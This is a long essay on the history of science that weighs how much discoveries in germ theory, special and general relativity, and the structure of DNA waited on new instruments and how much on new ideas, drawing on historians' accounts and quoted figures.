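Leeuwenhoek's microscopes had a single tiny lens held in a metal plate. In October 1676 he wrote to the Royal Society in London about "little animals" in water in which he had soaked pepper. According to Lane (2015), in *The unseen world*, the sizes he gave put the smallest under 3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), so they were bacteria. One of his surviving microscopes can show details smaller than 1 micrometre. The botanist Nehemiah Grew tried and failed to repeat the observation, but Robert Hooke succeeded in 1677 on his third attempt. Leeuwenhoek later found bacteria between his own teeth, so he knew they live in people.

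Others soon connected microscopic creatures with disease. *The vanishing link between animalcules and disease before the 19th century* (Robertson, 2022) cites an anonymous letter of 1677 suggesting that tiny worms in the air cause infections, and a book of 1720 in which Benjamin Marten blamed minute creatures for consumption. The French doctor Jean-Baptiste Goiffon gave the best argument in 1722. He reasoned that plague starts small and spreads through a whole country without weakening, whereas a lifeless poison would weaken as it divided, so the cause must be something that reproduces.

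The historian David Wootton thinks that effective medicine should have followed quickly from these beginnings. *Bad Medicine*, a London Review of Books review of his 2006 book, quotes his conclusion that an "intellectual revolution that should have taken place failed to occur." The reviewer objects that Wootton assigns praise and blame by modern standards. That is a fair criticism of how he writes history, but it doesn't settle whether he is right about what was possible.

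People at the time had decent reasons for doubt. Most doctors blamed *miasma*, bad air from filth and decay. In Carroll's interview *Thomas Levenson on The Mutual History of Humans and Germs*, Levenson, who has written a history of germ theory, points out that miasma adequately explained what people could observe, including why many neighbours fell ill together. The London physician Richard Mead rejected the idea of living contagion in 1720 because no observation supported it. He had no general prejudice against the idea, since in 1703 he had published in English an Italian doctor's report that a mite causes scabies. The mite is just large enough to pick out of the skin with a needle.

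Leeuwenhoek himself doubted that germs caused disease. In 1677 a student brought him fluid from a man with a venereal disease, and it was full of moving creatures, which were sperm. Leeuwenhoek found the same creatures in healthy males and correctly concluded that they did not cause the disease. When the Royal Society asked him about smallpox in 1722, he replied that sun and frost also raised blisters on his skin, but he offered to examine smallpox blisters if the local orphanage had any cases. He died the next year. Smallpox is caused by a virus that his lens could not show, so a careful test by the best microscopist alive would have counted against the germ theory.

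### Semmelweis and Snow

Doctors could also learn how a disease spreads without a microscope, by counting deaths. At the Vienna General Hospital, doctors and medical students staffed one maternity clinic and midwives the other, and the clinic a woman entered depended mainly on the day she arrived. Childbed fever, an infection that follows birth, killed many more women in the doctors' clinic. In March 1847 a professor at the hospital died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant in the doctors' clinic, noticed that the damage in the professor's body matched that in the dead mothers. He concluded that doctors' hands were carrying "cadaverous particles" from autopsies to the mothers, and in mid-May he had the doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

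Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the death rates from Semmelweis's monthly figures. Between July 1840 and October 1846, 2,117 of the 18,793 women in the doctors' clinic died, or 11.3 per cent. Between June 1847 and February 1849, 122 of 6,189 died, or 2.0 per cent. In 1848 the rate was 1.3 per cent in both clinics.

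The rate had also dropped before the washing began, to 4.9 per cent between November 1846 and March 1847, when another assistant, who seldom did autopsies, had taken Semmelweis's place. In April, after Semmelweis came back, the rate was 18.3 per cent. He did many autopsies and was probably infecting the women himself, so the earlier drop does not necessarily count against his case for washing.

Semmelweis's colleagues at first saw much weaker evidence than the full results, which he published only in 1861. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) explains that the early reports covered only the last seven months of 1847, when 3.04 per cent died. His superior thought the improvement was natural variation. Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, also objected that the trace of matter under a doctor's fingernails was too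 small to kill anyone. This was a good objection to lifeless particles. Semmelweis had the right practice but lacked Goiffon's idea, which had been in print for 125 years and would have answered Levy, because a trace of something that multiplies can kill.

He was also not the first to blame the people attending births. Alexander Gordon, a doctor in Aberdeen, traced childbed fever from patient to patient in 1795 and reported that he and the midwives had carried it. According to Levenson (2025) in *Why Germs Love Our Collective Amnesia*, people ignored this finding and others had to rediscover it over the next half century. Levenson blames beliefs about humanity's place in nature, which made it hard to imagine such small creatures harming people. That may be part of the explanation, but it does not fit Gordon's case well, since Gordon did not claim that a creature caused the disease. His claim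 was unwelcome because it accused doctors and midwives of killing their patients.

The London doctor John Snow had both a way to prevent cholera and most of the correct explanation for it. In 1849 he argued that the disease comes from some matter that multiplies in the gut and reaches other people through dirty hands and drinking water. He was able to test this in 1854 because two companies supplied water in the same streets of south London, often to neighbouring houses. The Lambeth company had recently moved its intake up the Thames, beyond the city's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall company still took water from the polluted stretch. Snow went from house to house asking which company supplied the people who had died. When the residents could not tell him, he could test the water for salt, because the polluted water had about forty times as much.

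Snow's *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856) reports 286 deaths in the first four weeks among the 266,516 people who got the polluted water, and 14 among the 173,748 who got the cleaner water, or 107 deaths per 100,000 people against 8. The University of East Anglia's *Snow’s “Grand Experiment”* reproduces his table for the first seven weeks, which shows 315 deaths per 10,000 houses for the company supplying the polluted water and 37 for the other. The test came five years after the idea, and faster thinking could not have brought it forward much, because it depended on one company moving its intake and on cholera then coming back.

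Snow also investigated an outbreak around a street pump in Soho and found that at least 61 of 73 people who died near it had drunk its water. His colleague Arthur Hassall examined the water under a microscope and saw many tiny creatures, which Snow dismissed as "of no importance" except as a sign of organic matter. Snow was probably right about those creatures, but a microscope was of little use to someone who could not tell a harmful microbe from a harmless one. That same year in Florence, Filippo Pacini saw the cholera bacterium in the intestines of people who had died of cholera and said that it caused the disease, but hardly anyone took notice for thirty years.

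### Lenses, dyes and cultures

To attribute a disease to a particular microbe, a researcher has to recognise the microbe, find it in the sick and not in the healthy, and show that it causes the disease on its own. Robertson suspects that the worst obstacle in Leeuwenhoek's time was that nobody could sort microbes into kinds. Lane notes that even in the 1750s, the taxonomist Carl Linnaeus put them all in one group called *Chaos*.

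Bad lenses partly explain why most microscopists after Leeuwenhoek saw less than he had. Glass bends blue light more than red, so a simple lens focuses the colours at different distances and surrounds an object with coloured fringes. Light passing through the edge of the lens also focuses closer to it than light passing through the middle, which blurs the image. In a compound microscope, a second lens magnifies the faults of the first. Leeuwenhoek largely avoided this by using one lens, but such lenses were so small that they strained the eyes, and he kept his methods secret. Most later microscopists used compound instruments.

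Opticians were already selling *achromatic* telescopes by 1760, which combine two kinds of glass so that the colour errors cancel. Microscope lenses are much smaller and harder to make, and combining several to get high magnification brought back the blur. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister, a London wine merchant, published a way to space the lenses so that they corrected one another's blur. Observers could now buy good microscopes and agree on what they saw. Lister's rule was an idea, so even this improvement in tools had been delayed by the lack of an idea.

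Koch's work on anthrax in the winter of 1875–76 needed little more than such a microscope. The anthrax bacterium is large and swarms in the blood of dying animals, where French doctors had seen it in 1850. Koch put a speck of infected tissue in a drop of fluid from an ox's eye, kept it warm and watched the rod-shaped bacteria multiply. He then moved a little of this to a fresh drop, repeating the transfer up to eight times. If each transfer carried over a hundredth of the material, eight would dilute the original tissue by a factor of 10¹⁶, leaving essentially nothing but what had grown. The last drop still killed mice, which gave Goiffon's argument experimental support.

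The tuberculosis bacterium was especially hard to see because it is thin, nearly transparent and scattered through diseased tissue. From 1856 chemists made bright synthetic dyes from coal tar for the textile industry, and in the 1870s microscopists found that some of these dyes coloured bacteria strongly. Koch soaked tuberculous tissue in a blue dye and then applied a brown one, which replaced the blue everywhere except in the bacteria. This let him check whether the same microbe was present in case after case.

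Koch also had to separate the tuberculosis bacterium from other microbes, which mix freely in a liquid. In 1881 he described growing bacteria on a solid surface, such as gelatin or a slice of boiled potato. Each cell stays where it lands and grows into a visible colony of its own kind, from which a researcher can start a pure culture. Gelatin melts at body temperature, so for tuberculosis Koch used blood serum that he had set by heating. His laboratory soon adopted agar, a seaweed jelly, at the suggestion of Fanny Hesse, who used it in her kitchen. With pure cultures he could give guinea pigs only the bacterium, and they developed tuberculosis. Newcastle University's *Louis Pasteur* dates Koch's discovery of the tuberculosis germ to 1882 and of the cholera germ to 1883–84.

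Solid culture, like Tycho's instruments, used materials that had been available for centuries. The dyes are a better example of a tool that science had to wait for, since they were not available in 1800.

### Pasteur's flask

Louis Pasteur's best-known experiment needed no new tool. Many people believed that microbes arise by themselves in decaying matter. If they were right, microbes in a sick body might be a result of the disease rather than its cause. In the 1760s Lazzaro Spallanzani had boiled broth in sealed flasks and found that nothing grew, but his critics answered that he had spoiled or shut out the air that life needs.

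Around 1860 Pasteur, a French chemist, answered this objection by heating the neck of a flask and drawing it out into a long S-shaped curve with an open end. He boiled broth inside the flask. Air could still get in, but dust and the microbes on it settled in the bend, and the broth stayed clear for months. When he broke off the neck, or tipped the broth into the bend and back, microbes grew within days.

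A glassblower could have made Pasteur's swan-necked flask in Leeuwenhoek's time, and Leeuwenhoek already rejected spontaneous generation. Counting from 1676, it took about 185 years for someone to think of the experiment. If the problem became clear only with Spallanzani, the delay was still nearly a century.

Pasteur was also lucky in his choice of broth. His opponent Félix Pouchet used hay, which often carries bacterial spores that survive boiling, and microbes grew in it even when he kept dust out. Researchers did not understand these spores until the 1870s. Someone who tried the swan-neck flask with hay in 1700 could have concluded that life arises by itself. Pasteur's experiment had practical results almost at once. The surgeon Joseph Lister, son of the lens designer, read Pasteur's work and in 1865 began treating wounds with carbolic acid to kill germs, without knowing which germs they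 were.

### Viruses

Researchers had good evidence for viruses long before they could see them. In 1884 Charles Chamberland, who worked with Pasteur, made a porcelain filter with pores too fine for bacteria. Dmitri Ivanovsky passed sap from diseased tobacco plants through such a filter in 1892, and the sap still infected healthy plants. He suspected a poison or a leaky filter. In 1898 Martinus Beijerinck showed that the filtered sap could infect one plant after another without losing strength, so the agent must multiply. Goiffon had reasoned the same way, but Beijerinck's argument persuaded people fairly quickly because the filter had ruled out bacteria.

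No improvement in lenses would have shown Beijerinck's virus. The smallest separation that a light microscope can resolve is about

d = λ / (2 NA),

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With green light of 0.55 micrometres and an excellent lens with an NA of 1.4, *d* is about 0.2 micrometres. The tobacco virus is a rod only 0.018 micrometres wide. Ernst Ruska and Max Knoll built the first electron microscope in 1931, and in 1939 Ruska and two colleagues published pictures of the virus.

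The thinking gap from Chamberland's filter to Beijerinck was therefore 14 years, and the testing gap from Beijerinck to the pictures was 41.

### Choosing an enabling date

For bacteria the thinking gap depends almost entirely on which tool one considers necessary.

| Enabling date | What became available | Discovery | Thinking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1676 | A lens that shows bacteria | Cause of anthrax, 1876 | 200 years |
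| 1830 | Good compound microscopes | Cause of anthrax, 1876 | 46 years |
| 1881 | Pure cultures on solid media | Cause of tuberculosis, 1882 | 1 year |

For anthrax, 1830 is a more realistic date than 1676, though 1676 is more plausible than it may seem. Leeuwenhoek's lenses could have shown anthrax rods, and he could have found eye fluid and mice in Delft. But he would have had to pick anthrax out of all the diseases around him, and hardly anyone else could have checked his result.

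The 1881 date fits only the broader claim that germ theory holds for many diseases, and it makes the delay seem almost entirely a wait for tools. If solid media are excluded because potatoes and gelatin were not new, the starting date moves back to the dyes of 1856, and the gap for tuberculosis becomes 26 years.

The end point is also open to dispute. In 1835 Agostino Bassi, an Italian lawyer and farmer, showed that a fungus causes a deadly, contagious disease of silkworms. The fungus covers the dead insects in a white powder visible to the naked eye. If his result counts as the first proof that a microbe causes disease, the gap from 1830 falls from 46 years to five, but the gap from 1676 is still 159 years.

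## Special and general relativity

Albert Einstein developed both theories of relativity without a new instrument. The special theory, published in 1905, describes how observers moving steadily past one another measure space and time. The general theory of 1915 explains gravity as the curvature of spacetime. The two theories are the strongest case in physics for the importance of ideas. But Einstein relied on a century of measurements of electricity, magnetism and light, and the thinking gap depends on which of those measurements he needed.

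### Maxwell against Newton

A passenger in a cruising aircraft can pour coffee just as they would at home, because nobody can detect steady motion from inside a closed room. This is the *principle of relativity*, which holds in Newton's mechanics. Speeds also add up in his mechanics, so someone who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train going at 100 passes the platform at 105.

In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell combined the laws of electricity and magnetism into one set of equations. They allow waves that travel through empty space at about 300,000 kilometres per second. This matched the measured speed of light, so Maxwell concluded that light is such a wave. The equations give the same speed, *c*, however the source moves. But by Newton's rules, someone chasing a light beam at half its speed should measure it at 150,000 kilometres per second, so Maxwell's equations would be wrong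 for that person. Physicists supposed that the equations hold exactly only for an observer at rest in the *ether*, an invisible medium thought to carry light as air carries sound.

The earth orbits the sun at 30 kilometres per second, a ten-thousandth of *c*, so the ether should stream past it. Experimenters looked for this wind and found nothing. Norton (2004), in *Einstein's Special Theory of Relativity and the Problems in the Electrodynamics*, explains how a formula of Augustin Fresnel's accounted for the early failures. Glass or water slows light from *c* to *c/n*. If the material itself moves at speed *v*, Fresnel proposed, it adds only

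v(1 − 1/n²)

to the speed of the light, and this is exactly the amount that hides any effect proportional to *v/c*. For water the formula gives less than half of *v*, and Hippolyte Fizeau confirmed it in 1851 by sending light through flowing water. An experimenter who still hoped to find the wind had to look for an effect proportional to (v/c)², or one part in a hundred million.

### The experiment of 1887

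The American physicist Albert Michelson first tried this in 1881. The effect he expected was barely larger than his measurement errors, and city vibrations disturbed his observations even at two in the morning. He tried again with the chemist Edward Morley. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along paths at right angles, and brought them back together. The recombined light forms bright and dark bands, called fringes, which shift if one half is delayed relative to the other.

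If each path has length *D*, light going out and back along the earth's motion travels about 2D(1 + v²/c²) through the ether, and light going across it travels 2D(1 + v²/2c²). The difference is Dv²/c². Turning the apparatus through a right angle swaps the two paths, so the total shift should be

2Dv²/c².

Extra mirrors lengthened *D* to 11 metres, or 20 million wavelengths, so the expected shift was 0.4 of the distance between fringes. The optics sat on a stone slab 1.5 metres square that floated on mercury and turned once every six minutes. Michelson and Morley, in *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (1887), reported that the actual shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected one and probably less than a fortieth. If it was less than a fortieth, the ether was moving past their laboratory at less than a sixth of the earth's orbital speed.

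### Lorentz, Poincaré and Einstein's step

The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz explained the result by supposing that objects shrink slightly in the direction of their motion through the ether. A contraction of about 55 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in one 11-metre path would cancel the expected shift. In a book of 1895 he also introduced *local time*,

t′ = t − vx/c²,

where *x* is the distance along the direction of motion. For two places 300,000 kilometres apart along the earth's path, local time differs by a ten-thousandth of a second. Lorentz regarded this as a mathematical device for solving Maxwell's equations in moving systems. By 1904 he had the complete rules for converting measurements between a resting and a moving system, now called the Lorentz transformation, which include a slowing of every process in the moving one.

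The French mathematician Henri Poincaré came closer still. In 1898 he argued that whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on a convention for setting clocks. In 1900 he pointed out that moving observers who set their clocks by exchanging light signals would get Lorentz's local time. But he kept the ether, and with it a distinction between true time and the apparent time of moving clocks.

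Einstein was then in his early twenties and would soon be a patent examiner in Bern. He had read Lorentz's 1895 book but did not know the work of 1904. *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* (Einstein, 1905) opens with a simpler problem that bothered him. Physicists said that when a magnet moves past a wire, the changing magnetic field creates an electric field, which drives a current. When the wire moves past the magnet, they said there is no electric field and the magnet pushes on the moving charges directly. The current is the same either way. Einstein found it unbearable that a theory described these as different events, and became convinced that only relative motion matters.

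To reconcile this with the behaviour of light, he tried for some time to replace Maxwell's theory with an *emission theory*, in which light travels at *c* relative to its source, but he could not make it work. A light wave has an intensity, a colour and a polarisation, and the source's speed cannot be determined from any of them.

In May 1905 Einstein discussed the problem with his friend Michele Besso, and the next day he had the answer. Suppose lamps at the two ends of a moving train flash, and a guard in the middle sees both flashes at once. The guard concludes the lamps flashed together. A person on the platform sees the guard moving away from the rear flash and toward the front one, so the rear flash had farther to travel. If both flashes move at *c* for this person too, the rear lamp must have flashed first. People in relative motion therefore disagree about which distant events are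 simultaneous, and because measuring a speed requires clocks in two places, they can all measure *c* for the same beam. Einstein finished the paper five or six weeks later. He obtained Lorentz's equations from two assumptions, the principle of relativity and a speed of light independent of its source's motion, and called the ether superfluous.

### How much Michelson and Morley mattered

Robert Millikan, once Michelson's junior colleague, described special relativity as essentially a generalisation from Michelson's experiment, and textbooks repeated this for decades. The physicist and historian Gerald Holton challenged the story in 1969. *From Drag to Invariance* (2025) summarises Holton's view that the story succeeded because the theory had few experimental confirmations in its early years, and physicists such as Planck therefore kept citing Michelson's experiment.

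Einstein's own statements about the Michelson-Morley experiment conflict. In 1954 he wrote that he could not remember whether he had known of it in 1905. But in a 1921 talk at a Chicago school, he said that he had wondered as a student how to detect the earth's motion through the ether, and had then learned that others, Michelson in particular, had already tried. *On the role of the Michelson-Morley experiment* (van Dongen, 2009) examines the notes of this talk and also cites an 1899 letter in which Einstein mentions reading a review of thirteen such experiments, including Michelson and Morley's. Van Dongen trusts the 1921 account more because Einstein later came to believe that physicists find theories through mathematics, and tended to remember his own work that way.

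This is good evidence that Einstein knew of the Michelson-Morley experiment, but much weaker evidence that it was decisive. An emission theory also predicts that the fringes will not move, so he could not have inferred from the result that the speed of light is independent of its source. According to *How the Michelson and Morley experiment was reinterpreted by special relativity* (2024), he cited it after 1905 only as support for the principle of relativity, of which he said he was already convinced. He recalled Fizeau's 1851 experiment and Bradley's 1728 discovery of the yearly shift in the apparent positions of stars as more important.

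### Railway clocks and telegraphs

Galison argues that the idea owed something to technology of another kind. In Galison and Burnett's *Einstein's Time* (2003), a conversation about his book *Einstein's Clocks, Poincaré's Maps*, he describes noticing the synchronised clocks on a station platform and wondering whether Einstein had noticed them too. Railways needed a common time along their lines. Switzerland was a centre of clockmaking, and inventors were sending the Bern patent office designs for clocks linked by electrical signals. Poincaré was even more closely connected to clock synchronisation, because he helped run the French Bureau of Longitude. Its surveyors compared clocks by telegraph to determine longitude, and routinely corrected for the time the signal took to arrive.

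Galison says that the clocks did not cause Einstein's idea. He thinks the question of simultaneity arose in physics, philosophy and engineering at about the same time, and that none of the three drove the others. Martínez (2004), in *Material History and Imaginary Clocks*, finds the case for Poincaré good but thinks Poincaré's work followed a clearer order than Galison allows, from longitude to philosophy in 1898 and then to physics in 1900. He finds the evidence for Einstein thin. Einstein never wrote that patents had interested him in time, but he did credit the philosophers David Hume and Ernst Mach. Galison also describes Einstein explaining his discovery to Besso while pointing at two clock towers. Martínez traced this story to a colleague's recollection from 1955, in which Einstein only asks the colleague to imagine clocks on two towers and Besso does not appear.

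Setting clocks by signals is also compatible with Newton's absolute time, and Poincaré, who knew more about the practice than anyone else in physics, did not give up the ether. The answer therefore cannot have come from the technology, though the technology may have made the question easier to ask.

### From a falling man to the field equations

Special relativity does not cover gravity. In 1907 Einstein realised that a man falling from a roof would not feel his weight. Nobody in a small closed box can tell whether it is standing on the earth or accelerating through empty space at 9.8 metres per second squared. This is the *equivalence principle*, and it depends on the old observation that all bodies fall at the same rate. A beam of light crossing an accelerating box would appear to curve, so gravity must bend light.

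In 1911 Einstein calculated how much the sun bends starlight that just grazes it. His formula, 2*GM*/(*c*²*R*), where *G* is the gravitational constant, *c* is the speed of light, and *M* and *R* are the sun's mass and radius, gives about 0.87 arcseconds. The correct value is twice that. He had allowed for gravity's effect on time but not for its effect on the geometry of space, which contributes an equal amount.

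To include the geometry, Einstein needed mathematics that Bernhard Riemann had begun in 1854 and others had developed by about 1900. His friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, introduced him to it in 1912. Its central object is the *metric*, a set of ten numbers at each point from which one can calculate the distances and times between neighbouring events. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, shows from Einstein's notes that he came very close to the final theory in late 1912. Misunderstandings about the physics delayed him by about three years, and in 1913 he and Grossmann published a different theory.

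Mercury's orbit gave him a good test. The orbit slowly turns, so that its closest point to the sun, the *perihelion*, moves forward. The pull of the other planets explains more than 500 arcseconds of this per century. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found 38 arcseconds left over, which Simon Newcomb revised to 43 in 1882. Janssen and Renn (2021) report in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* that Einstein and Besso calculated the new theory's prediction in June 1913. They first got 1,821 arcseconds because they had used a mass for the sun that was ten times too large, and the corrected answer was 18. Einstein kept quiet about this result and went on working on the theory. Janssen and Renn think this was reasonable, since a theory that explains part of a discrepancy may only be incomplete.

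By late 1915 he had other reasons to give the theory up. He went back to an approach he had abandoned in 1912, and on 18 November he presented a new calculation for Mercury. The perihelion should advance on each orbit by

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where *a* is half the long axis of the orbit and *e* its eccentricity. This comes to 0.1035 arcseconds, and Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43. Einstein later said the result had given him heart palpitations. A week later he presented the final equations:

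R_μν − ½ R g_μν = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν.

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, which follows from the metric *g*, and the right side describes the energy and momentum present.

Mercury's orbit gave Einstein a reason to reject one theory and trust another, but he did not arrive at either theory through it. In 1952 he wrote that the equations would be convincing even if none of the usual tests had succeeded.

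### From the eclipse to gravitational waves

Astronomers can photograph stars close to the sun only during a total eclipse. The German astronomer Erwin Freundlich went to Crimea for the eclipse of August 1914 to test Einstein's 1911 prediction that the sun's gravity would deflect starlight by 0.87 arcseconds, but war broke out and the Russians interned him. The actual deflection is about twice that, so a successful expedition would have appeared to refute Einstein.

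The next attempt came after the theory was complete. On 29 May 1919 Arthur Eddington photographed an eclipse from the island of Príncipe, and a team from Greenwich photographed it from Sobral in Brazil. They compared the plates with others showing the same stars at night. Eddington's plates gave a deflection at the sun's edge of 1.61 arcseconds, with an error of about 0.3, and the best plates from Sobral gave 1.98, with an error of about 0.12. The general theory predicts 1.75. A second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to the 1911 value, but its images were blurred and the astronomers set them aside. The discrepancy made the result less clear than the newspapers reported, though an expedition to Australia in 1922 supported it. The telescopes and photographic plates were of kinds astronomers had used since the 1890s, so they could have made this test earlier if they had had the theory.

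Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) in the United States first detected one only on 14 September 2015. A passing wave very slightly stretches space in one direction while squeezing it in another, and then the reverse. Each LIGO detector is an enlarged version of Michelson's apparatus, with two arms 4 kilometres long. The 2015 wave changed the difference in their lengths by about one part in 10²¹, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. Michelson and Morley could not have detected a change several hundred million times larger.

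To detect gravitational waves, the builders of LIGO needed powerful, very steady lasers and vacuum tubes running the length of each detector's arms. They hung 40-kilogram mirrors from chains of pendulums to isolate them from the shaking of the ground, and built two detectors 3,000 kilometres apart so that a local disturbance would not register in both. Theoretical doubts caused some of the delay in detecting the waves. Einstein himself doubted in 1936 that they existed, and theorists argued until the late 1950s about whether they carry energy, but the detectors also needed lasers, which did not exist before 1960.

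| Prediction | Made | Confirmed | Testing gap | What the test used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving clocks run slow | 1905 | 1938 | 33 years | Light from fast hydrogen ions |
| Clocks run slower lower down | 1907 | 1960 | 53 years | Gamma rays in a 22.5-metre tower |
| The sun bends light by 1.75 arcseconds | 1915 | 1919 | 4 years | Photographs of an eclipse |
| Gravitational waves | 1916 | 2015 | 99 years | Laser interferometers |

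The last gap falls to 63 years if indirect evidence counts. By 1979 astronomers had found that a pulsar and a star orbiting each other were moving closer together at the rate expected if they were losing energy to gravitational waves.

### How much sooner

The most sensible enabling date for special relativity is about 1887. Michelson and Morley reported their result that year, and by the end of 1888 Heinrich Hertz had produced Maxwell's waves in his laboratory, giving physicists strong reason to trust Maxwell's equations. That makes the thinking gap 18 years. Norton thinks that the theory could not have arisen before nineteenth-century electrodynamics and "could not be stopped" after it. Its predictions differ noticeably from those of Newton's theory only at speeds near that of light, so nobody could have found it by watching apples or planets. This is a difficulty for the claim, discussed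 later, that a superintelligence could infer relativity from a few video frames.

It is logically possible that the relativity of simultaneity could have been discovered much earlier. Norton's *Discovering the Relativity of Simultaneity* suggests that Einstein may have got the idea from starlight instead of clocks. The yearly shift that Bradley measured in the apparent positions of stars is a tilt in the direction of their arriving light. If light is a wave and the principle of relativity applies to it, the wave front must tilt too. Its two ends then arrive together for one observer and at different times for another, which is the relativity of simultaneity. Physicists had Bradley's measurement and a wave theory of light by the 1820s, about eighty years before Einstein. But an ether at rest also explained the tilt, and they had no reason yet to suspect that the principle of relativity covered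 light.

Counting from 1887, the thinking gap for general relativity is 28 years, nearly all of it spent on reasoning. Riemann could hardly have reached the theory in 1854, though he speculated about physical causes for the geometry of space. For anything moving as slowly as a planet, gravity comes almost entirely from the part of the metric that concerns time, so someone who curved space alone could not have explained why an apple falls. Including time in the geometry required special relativity first. Faster thinkers might have worked out both theories by the early 1890s. They could have checked general relativity immediately against the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's precession and photographed an eclipse within a decade or so, but they would have waited more than 120 years for gravitational waves.

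Einstein probably hastened general relativity more than special relativity. Lorentz and Poincaré had most of the mathematics of special relativity in 1905. The mathematician David Hilbert was racing Einstein to the final equations of general relativity in November 1915, but he had taken up the problem after hearing Einstein lecture on it that summer.

Someone who reached either theory early would also have had trouble showing that it was right. Lorentz's ether theory makes the same predictions as special relativity, so no experiment can distinguish them. Emission theories survived until 1913, when Willem de Sitter pointed out that they would make the orbits of double stars look distorted. In 1906 Walter Kaufmann's measurements of fast electrons favoured a rival theory by Max Abraham, and Einstein had to hope that the measurements were wrong, as later experiments indicated.

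There were other possible explanations for the advance of Mercury's perihelion. Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, which astronomers looked for and never found. Asaph Hall showed in 1894 that gravity would produce the advance if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, though the moon's motion soon counted against this. In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger attributed the advance to dust near the sun, which was harder to rule out. Gunnar Nordström's theory of gravity, published in 1912 and 1913, was simpler than Einstein's and agreed with special relativity. It predicted that Mercury's orbit would turn slightly in the wrong direction, but a supporter could have attributed the difference to Seeliger's dust. It also predicted that the sun does not bend light, and nobody had photographic evidence against this until 1919.

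## The structure and sequencing of DNA

James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953 with the help of an X-ray photograph taken less than a year before, whereas Einstein had worked out general relativity largely from measurements that were decades old. Biologists later learned to read the order of the units in DNA, and people and computers have since made further discoveries by searching the stored sequences.

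DNA is a long chain of nucleotides, each made of a sugar, a phosphate group and one of four bases: adenine (A), thymine (T), guanine (G) or cytosine (C). In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues in New York reported that DNA can carry inherited traits from one bacterium to another, but nobody yet knew how the chains fit together or how a cell copies them.

### What X-rays could show

A DNA molecule is 2 nanometres wide, a hundredth of the smallest separation a light microscope can resolve. X-rays have short enough wavelengths, but nobody could make a lens to focus them into a picture of a molecule. Crystallographers instead send X-rays through a crystal or fibre and record the directions in which they come out. Waves that bounce off parallel layers of atoms reinforce one another when

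nλ = 2d sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength, *d* the distance between layers, θ the angle between the beam and the layers, and *n* a whole number. William and Lawrence Bragg, father and son, built the method on this rule from 1912. With X-rays of 0.154 nanometres, layers 0.34 nanometres apart turn the beam through 26 degrees. A structure that repeats every 3.4 nanometres gives much closer spots, about 2.6 degrees apart.

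The film records how bright each spot is, but not how the waves that made it line up with the waves that made the other spots. Without that information, a crystallographer cannot calculate the structure directly. In 1950, crystallographers usually guessed a structure, worked out the pattern it would produce and compared that with the film, so even with an excellent photograph they still had to think of the right structure.

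Rosalind Franklin, a chemist at King's College London, found that DNA fibres take one form when fairly dry and another when wet. Earlier X-ray photographs had blurred the two together. In May 1952 she and her student Raymond Gosling exposed the wet form to X-rays for about sixty hours to photograph it. The spots made an X, the pattern a helix produces. Their spacing showed that the helix repeats every 3.4 nanometres and that the bases are stacked 0.34 nanometres apart, so there are ten to a turn. One expected row of spots was missing, which fits two strands unevenly spaced along the axis. The photograph did not show how the bases on one strand meet those on the other.

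Jogalekar writes that John Randall, the physicist who brought Franklin and her colleague Maurice Wilkins to King's, had spent the start of the war improving radar transmitters.

### Pauling's helix and the right one

Linus Pauling, at the California Institute of Technology, was probably the best structural chemist in the world. In 1951 he published the alpha helix, a common shape in proteins. He had found it by building models from known bond lengths and angles. He and Robert Corey tried the same approach on DNA and submitted their structure on the last day of 1952. It had three strands instead of two, with the phosphates in the middle and the bases pointing outward.

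Pauling worked from old photographs that mixed the two forms of DNA, and he estimated the number of strands from the density of the fibres without properly allowing for the water in them. He also made a chemical error that did not come from his data. To hold the core of his model together, he gave each phosphate group a hydrogen atom. In the water in a cell, the phosphates lose those hydrogens and become negatively charged, so they would have pushed the three strands apart. Watson and Crick noticed this as soon as they read the paper, and could check it in Pauling's own textbook.

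Comparing Pauling with Watson and Crick is therefore an imperfect test of how much data matter, especially since Pauling had spent only about a month on the problem. A better test is to compare Watson and Crick's final model with their own earlier one. In late 1951, before Franklin took her best photographs, they built a model that, like Pauling's, had three strands with the phosphates inside. Franklin saw at once that it was wrong because it left no room for the water she had measured.

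Fourteen months later, Watson and Crick had much more evidence. Wilkins showed Watson the photograph in January 1953. In February Crick read a report that the King's group had written for its funders, and realised from the symmetry Franklin had recorded that the two strands run in opposite directions. They also had the results of Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist in New York. He had used paper chromatography, a technique from 1944 that separates chemicals by how far they travel along damp paper, to show that DNA contains about as much A as T and about as much G as C, whatever the species.

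Watson had been trying to pair each base with its own kind, using the molecular shapes printed in textbooks. Jerry Donohue, an American chemist who shared the office, told him that the textbooks had some hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. On 28 February Watson moved corrected cardboard shapes around on his desk and saw that A with T has the same outline as G with C. These pairs fit between two evenly spaced backbones in any order, and they explain Chargaff's ratios. They also suggest how DNA is copied, because the sequence of each strand determines the sequence of the other.

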